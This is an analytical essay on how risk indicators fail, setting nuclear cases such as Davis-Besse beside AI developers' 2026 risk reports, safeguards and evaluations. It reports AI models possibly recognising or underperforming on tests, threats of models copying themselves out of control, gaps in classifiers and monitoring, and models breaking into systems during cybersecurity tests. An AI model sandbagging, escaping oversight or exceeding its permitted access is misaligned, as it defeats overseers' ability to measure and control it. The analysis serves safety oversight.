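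Anthropic removed nuclear risks from its list although few hazards arouse more dread, so dread alone can't have determined its choices. But without published estimates, outsiders can't tell whether the company removed these risks because it had calculated that they were small or because it had turned its attention to other things. A company could make such choices easier to judge by publishing the threats it considered and rejected, with a rough probability and severity for each.

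### Dread as a judgement of value

Slovic has long argued that the public's idea of risk includes legitimate concerns that experts' death counts leave out. The League's members knew that nuclear power killed few people in an average year. They may still have objected because they hadn't chosen the danger and couldn't control it, and because it might make a region uninhabitable. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept risks about a thousand times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones. Someone who skis but objects to a chemical plant next door may understand the odds of being harmed by either.

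The number of people who die at once can matter for similar reasons. Gigerenzer mentions a possible evolutionary explanation, that suddenly losing many members could push a small band of hunter-gatherers below the number it needed to survive. A band of 40 can replace one person lost each year for 30 years, but it probably can't recover from losing 30 people in a day. This explanation is speculative, but the two losses do differ in a way that a count of deaths doesn't measure. The Frontier Model Forum's criteria also give weight to scale and irreversibility, as do regulators who set stricter limits for accidents that kill many people together.

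This defence justifies giving some harms more weight, but not ignoring their probability. Suppose a government counts the $500 billion epidemic as four times worse than its dollar cost because some of the damage is irreversible. In the cost-loss rule, the threshold for spending $1 billion on precautions that halve the damage falls from 0.4 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The government is applying its values consistently, and it would still take the precautions at a risk of 1 per cent but not at 0.01 per cent. The defence does not cover somebody who would pay the same $100 to remove either a one-in-a-million or a one-in-100,000 risk of a horrible cancer. However horrible the disease, removing ten times as much risk should be worth about ten times as much, at least for sums that people can easily afford.

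People who dread a threat may not know whether they think it likely or merely unacceptable, so the two judgements are hard to separate in practice. An institution can at least record the probability, the expected deaths and any extra weight for irreversibility or lack of consent separately. The public can then argue about the extra weight without having to dispute the probability, which experts can revise without overruling anyone's values.

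### Does talk of AI catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Some critics think attention to AI catastrophe has a more immediate drawback. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. These critics assume that people have limited concern, so fear of extinction leaves less for problems such as bias and misinformation.

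*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each group read five news headlines with short introductions about one topic, either AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes or, in the later experiments, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

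Reading headlines about AI catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read. In the second experiment, the catastrophe headlines reduced the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such reduction in the larger third experiment.

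These results are good evidence against a strong distraction effect from a few headlines. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, and they don't show how legislators divide their time or companies their testing budgets, where time or money spent on one risk can't be spent on another. They also suggest that AI catastrophe may not be especially salient to the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for advocacy groups, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to picture exponential growth. They report that concern rises more when messages describe nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health.

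## What the indicators can miss

A threat can still surprise an institution that chose its indicators carefully. The method rests on an argument with five premises:

1. The threat is on the institution's list.
2. Something measurable changes before the harm happens.
3. The measurement follows that change accurately.
4. The change comes early enough for people to act.
5. A response exists that works, and somebody will carry it out.

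If all five are true, people who watch the indicator and follow the plan should prevent most of the harm. If any is false, the reading may stay low until the harm arrives, and people can't tell from the reading alone that something is wrong. For example, if the float in the river town's gauge jams, the gauge shows the same low figure on a wet night as on a dry one.

### Threats with no indicator

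Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 lists eight ways in which a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, could contribute to a catastrophe. They include undermining safety research and copying itself out of the company's control. Mowshowitz points out that the list covers intentional harm and excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, although most of what went wrong at OpenAI that summer looked to him like incidental damage. He also objects that preparing for eight named dangers shows little about whether a developer is prepared for one it did not name.

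According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its report's estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Cyberattacks are not one of the report's main threats. Anthropic thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company changed its rating because of events that its argument did not cover.

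This is also the best reply to Mowshowitz, since people who keep a list can still respond to a threat that isn't on it. Many safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, also work against threats nobody has listed. Longer lists would help too, since Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't systematically write down how people might misuse their systems.

Some listed threats give no measurable warning. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck Parkfield, California, six times between 1857 and 1966, an average of 22 years apart. In 1985 the US Geological Survey forecast that another would strike by 1993. Scientists surrounded the fault with instruments and agreed alert levels with the state. In October 1992 a smaller earthquake set off the highest alert, and officials warned of a 37 per cent chance of a large one within three days. The expected earthquake did not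 come until September 2004, and the instruments recorded no clear sign beforehand.

California can manage without a warning sign because its building codes protect people whether or not anyone predicts an earthquake. AI developers can likewise adopt cheap safeguards without waiting for a threshold to be crossed, as Karnofsky wants them to. This approach doesn't work for safeguards that are too expensive to keep in place permanently, which are the ones for which a company most wants a warning.

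### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked tube and corroded more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the water in. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had given way and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

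The indicators at Davis-Besse had given no warning. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an audit for Congress, confirms that the plant received only green ratings from April 2000, when the NRC introduced colour ratings, until workers discovered the hole. The indicators that FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, reported included coolant leakage.

Other signs were visible for years:

| Sign | Usual level | What staff saw | Reaction |
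|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant leakage from unknown sources | 0.06 gallons a minute or less | 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute after a repair in 1999 | Below the limit of 1 gallon |
| Acid on the air coolers | Seldom needed cleaning | 28 cleanings from late 1998 to May 2001 | Became routine maintenance |
| Clogged filters in radiation monitors | Replaced monthly | Replaced as often as daily | Inspectors called it a "distraction to plant personnel" |
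| Deposits on the vessel lid | – | Photographs of rust-coloured acid in 2000 | An inspector assumed the owner would clean it |

Leakage was about three times its usual rate but only a fifth of the limit. NRC rules forbade any leak through the reactor vessel itself, but the indicator measured total leakage from unidentified sources. Until 1999, a larger leak from a faulty valve elsewhere hid the one from the vessel's lid.

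The limit also could not have given enough lead time. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* cites tests in which boric acid removed about 4 inches of steel a year. Leaks too small for the plant's instruments to measure could cause corrosion this fast. At that rate, acid would get through the 6.63-inch lid in about 20 months, less than the two years between the plant's refuelling inspections.

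The danger was already known. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a US Energy Department summary, mentions two earlier cases, both in 1987. In 1993 the NRC and the industry considered this kind of corrosion. They thought severe damage unlikely because they expected plant operators to notice a leak first, so their low estimate depended on the indicator working.

Green ratings also made the problem harder to find. Working notes from the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002) record that inspectors couldn't go beyond routine checks without a finding worse than green. But they might have needed those extra checks to get one. NRC managers also saw Davis-Besse as a good performer and sent their limited staff to plants with known problems.

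The NRC also had trouble choosing a response. After inspectors found badly cracked tubes at a South Carolina plant, it asked similar plants to inspect theirs by the end of 2001. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its plant's refuelling shutdown on 31 March. The NRC drafted an order to close FirstEnergy's plant but then accepted a shutdown in mid-February. It estimated the added risk at about 1 in 18,500 a year, or 1 in 185,000 for the seven-week delay. GAO found that even this estimate exceeded the risk the NRC normally accepted. It also found that the NRC had no specific guidance on shutdowns and had not analysed how uncertain the estimate was. The NRC replied that its guidance was sufficient.

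In the NRC's defence, the inspection it asked for led to the discovery before anyone was hurt. The agency's preliminary analysis suggested that the lid would have lasted another 2 to 13 months after the February shutdown. Even the shutdown date FirstEnergy preferred was about two weeks before the earliest estimated failure. But nobody knew this when the NRC agreed to the delay, so it was lucky that the plant had any margin.

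The task force concluded that the corrosion was preventable and that someone needed to consider the signs together. It also found that the plant's engineering staff had fallen from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001, and that managers put production first. The NRC's colour ratings didn't directly measure staffing or managers' priorities. GAO wanted a method for detecting this kind of decline early, but the NRC objected that this would mean taking over the owner's job of managing the plant.

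### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. His subject was monetary policy, where a link between two economic quantities could disappear once a central bank tried to steer one by controlling the other. A later version, often called Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

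An indicator usually rises and falls with a risk because both have the same causes. Worn equipment, for instance, makes a reactor more dangerous and also causes unplanned shutdowns. An operator with a reason to keep the number of shutdowns low can repair the equipment, or it can keep the reactor running when it should stop. Suppose a plant has five faults that each require a shutdown, and the indicator changes from green to white after more than three shutdowns. If operators keep the reactor running through two of the faults, the indicator stays green, but the plant is more dangerous than if they had stopped all five times.

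Davis-Besse had a milder version of this problem. Cleaning the air coolers restored their normal readings and so eased the pressure to find the leak, which didn't require anyone to be dishonest.

The problem gets worse when the people being measured also choose the measure. Suppose a company has five reasonable tests, and a dangerous model has an independent 30 per cent chance of looking safe on each. If someone picks one test beforehand, the chance of false reassurance is 30 per cent. If the company runs all five and then decides which to believe, it has at least one reassuring result 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7^5). Its staff may sincerely think that the test that reassured them was the best one.

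Anthropic has changed its threshold for new kinds of biological weapons. The Next Web reports that the old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, while the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report acknowledges that the company's models may give relevant attackers significant help but says they don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may be an improvement, since "significantly help" is vague. Mowshowitz thinks AI replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now considers only that scenario. Outsiders could judge the change more easily if Anthropic had made it before its models approached the old threshold.

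### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is saturated when capable models get nearly full marks, as Astra did on ExploitBench. Differences too small to show up on such a test can matter a great deal in practice. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 98 per cent of the time and another 99.8 per cent. They would score about the same on a short quiz, but on a 100-step project where one mistake ruins the result, the first would succeed 13 per cent of the time (0.98^100) and the second 82 per cent (0.998^100).

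Saturation had already affected Anthropic's conclusions by February 2026, when the company published its first Risk Report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, models had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work. Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Even if all 16 had agreed, nearly a fifth of a larger staff could have thought otherwise.

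Anthropic has since built a harder test from problems its researchers had already solved, leaving out those that its Mythos Preview model solved reliably. Mythos Preview finds the root cause in 54.8 per cent of the remaining problems, and an unreleased model called Model 2 in 62.8 per cent. Anthropic considers 85 per cent the level at which a model could replace its research staff. Three more gains of the same size would take a model past that level. However, the test may not rank models reliably, since the later Mythos 5 scored only 50.3 per cent.

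Models may also recognise a test or underperform on it, so a low score is not conclusive either. Defenders of testing can reply that a saturated test was still useful while scores were low, and that saturation is itself a warning. This is a good reason to keep using tests, provided that companies stop counting a test as evidence of safety once a model gets a full score. They also need to have the next test ready by then, and the most realistic tests take the longest to build.

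### A safeguard that was switched off

A good reading on a key control indicator means little where the safeguard isn't running. Anthropic introduced classifiers to block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but often too weakly to keep out even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about.

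The cause was a label for internal traffic that turned off both the blocking and the logging. Nobody could have found a dangerous exchange by reviewing the logs, because the exchanges were not recorded. The classifiers could still have performed well in every test run on them alone.

Some simple arithmetic shows why coverage matters. Suppose classifiers stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests in the traffic they check, but 2 per cent of dangerous requests come by a route they don't check. The share that gets through is:

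0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 100% = 2.98%

This is about three times what the test result suggests. Improving the classifiers to 99.9 per cent would lower it only to 2.1 per cent, while closing the gap would lower it to 1 per cent. A company could detect such gaps by regularly sending, through every route, a harmless dummy request that the classifiers should block.

Anthropic later searched the exchanges with another of its models, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, though less so if the search missed many dangerous exchanges. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but it now considered it more likely that there were other gaps it didn't know about.

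It also revised its February rating for weapons of known types from "very low" to "low", which ai.rud.is calls a quiet retroactive downgrade. The February report did not consider the contractor platforms, so careful scoring of everything in it could not have revealed the problem.

Other controls failed in similar ways. Filters meant to keep certain research transcripts out of training data had the wrong settings for several generations of models before anyone noticed. Rep. Casar's office is investigating break-ins by Anthropic's models during cybersecurity tests, and says in a letter that the earliest went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began checking its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

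Anthropic deserves credit for finding the classifier gap and publishing the details. No rival has released anything comparable about its own safeguards. A company that disclosed nothing would look safer but might have worse gaps.

### Deep uncertainty and slow harm

Uncertainty is deep when people disagree about how a harm would happen as well as how likely it is. The town's engineer doesn't know whether the river will flood tonight but does know how rivers flood. According to Jackson and colleagues, experts on catastrophic AI risk dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the numbers in them. Traditional risk assessment assumes that analysts can specify most failures in advance. That assumption works reasonably well for pumps, but people can use an AI model for almost any task, and its mistakes can look like correct answers.

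An average of expert estimates can mislead under deep uncertainty. Suppose half the experts accept a theory that makes a catastrophe 10 per cent likely, and half accept one that makes it 0.01 per cent likely. The average is about 5 per cent, an estimate none of them holds. An observation that fits only one of the theories might settle the disagreement, but more data about one theory's details won't. The experts here disagree about which calculation to do, which is a different problem from the chance that a calculation yielding a tiny probability is flawed.

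Some harms grow without crossing a threshold, like the "risk creep" that developers miss when they compare each model only with the last. A running total can reveal such growth. At Davis-Besse, leakage after the 1999 repair was about 0.14 gallons a minute above normal, which adds up to roughly 74,000 gallons a year. A rule that required a search after 5,000 extra gallons would have triggered one in under four weeks. It would also have led to searches for harmless leaks.

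A slow AI catastrophe might have no such total to measure. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence step by step as companies and governments needed less human work and cooperation. This could happen without any single model crossing a threshold. The best argument for worrying less about a slow harm is that it leaves more time to respond, but that time helps only if somebody is responsible for managing the total harm and it is still reversible when they act.

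### Comparing the remedies

A wide margin helps when an indicator is roughly right but imprecise. If the leakage limit had been 0.2 gallons a minute, Davis-Besse would sometimes have exceeded it after 1999. But a wide margin doesn't help with leaks too small to measure or threats nobody measures, and it causes more false alarms.

Open-ended testing is better suited to unlisted threats, because testers look for anything that could go wrong. A METR employee who tried to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those the company already knew about. Mowshowitz suggests giving every kind of activity a small chance of inspection and having monitors flag anything they can't explain. The results of open-ended testing are hard to turn into a threshold, because a month without findings may only mean that the testers lacked time or imagination.

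Outside reviewers can challenge a company's reasoning. METR (2026) published two reviews of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report, one of the original and one anticipating Anthropic's changes. But reviewers who only check whether a document supports its conclusions will probably miss a platform that the document leaves out. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of the August report but has not done so.

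Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a section of the August draft with internal records. The review took 24 minutes and included three criticisms, which the company published. One was that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave. This kind of review is quick and can cover a lot of material, but a company's own model can't replace an independent reviewer, especially in judging whether that model is safe.

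Giving estimates as ranges shows how much a decision depends on what nobody knows. In the August report, Anthropic estimates the risk from new biological weapons in three steps. According to Mowshowitz, the report gives each capable group a 1 to 10 per cent chance of making an attempt, each attempt a 1 to 10 per cent chance of success, and each successful group a 5 to 20 per cent chance per decade of using or accidentally releasing the weapon. Multiplying these gives a risk per decade of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for one group, and between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 for ten groups. The range for ten groups matches the one he cites from the report.

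The high end is 400 times the low end, but even a range this wide can settle some decisions. It is equivalent to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 a year. Suppose the weapon would cause $50 trillion of damage and a precaution would halve that. The cost-loss rule gives:

| Yearly cost of the precaution | Worth it if the yearly risk exceeds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 250,000 | Worth it anywhere in the range |
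| $1 billion | 1 in 25,000 | Depends on the true risk |
| $100 billion | 1 in 250 | Not worth it anywhere in the range |

A single best estimate would give a definite answer in all three cases, and the reader could not tell that the middle one was much less secure. But a range can also mislead if its limits are wrong. Mowshowitz thinks several of Anthropic's figures are too low, and a higher upper limit could change the answer in the last case.

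Planners can also choose signposts, which are observations that would lead them to change course, and revise the plan as evidence arrives. Britain's Environment Agency does this for flooding along the Thames. Under a plan that runs to the end of the century, it tracks indicators such as sea level and matches defences to the rate of change. In 2023 the agency brought forward the deadline for raising some defences from 2065 to 2050. This approach works well for a rising sea, but AI developers would need to review their plans every few months and have someone outside the company approve any loosening of them.

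A developer can replace fixed levels with what engineers call a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), an early AI example, concluded that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models' own misaligned actions was very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic published it with an internal review and an independent one by METR. Developers can add new kinds of evidence to a safety case when a test saturates, and readers can see which claims matter most. The report acknowledges, for example, that many of its claims would fail if the models had strong abilities to act covertly.

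A fixed threshold is cruder than a written argument but harder to argue around, because people can usually write an argument for what they already believe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had completed a written safety case for the Nimrod not long before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had generally assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years.

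Developers could combine the two by stating in advance which observations would refute an argument and how they would respond. If the August report depends on models being unable to act covertly, Anthropic could specify which test result would make it withdraw that claim and restrict the models. An outside reviewer could then judge whether the result had occurred, which is easier than judging whether a 186-page argument is persuasive.

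### Judgement has the same gaps

People who favour numbers can fairly reply that unquantified judgement has most of the same weaknesses. Someone who relies on it can also overlook a threat, misread the evidence or notice it too late, and outsiders find it harder to see where that person went wrong. Before the NRC introduced its colours in 2000, its officials already considered Davis-Besse's owner a good performer. The inspectors who might have recognised the rust were also using their judgement. Anthropic's "low" and "very low" have no strict definition either, so nobody can say whether the revised rating means twice the risk or a hundred times the risk.

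The leakage figures at Davis-Besse support this reply. They had tripled, and anyone who compared them with the plant's own past could see it. The mistake was to stop asking questions whenever the figure was below 1 gallon. A green rating can therefore do harm, because busy people take it as permission to look elsewhere.

After 2002 the NRC required its resident inspectors to spend about half an hour a day reading each plant's records of problems, whatever the plant's colour, and to look for trends twice a year. GAO estimated that this added about 200 hours of work per reactor per year. The NRC recently cut routine inspection hours, which probably leaves less time for this work.
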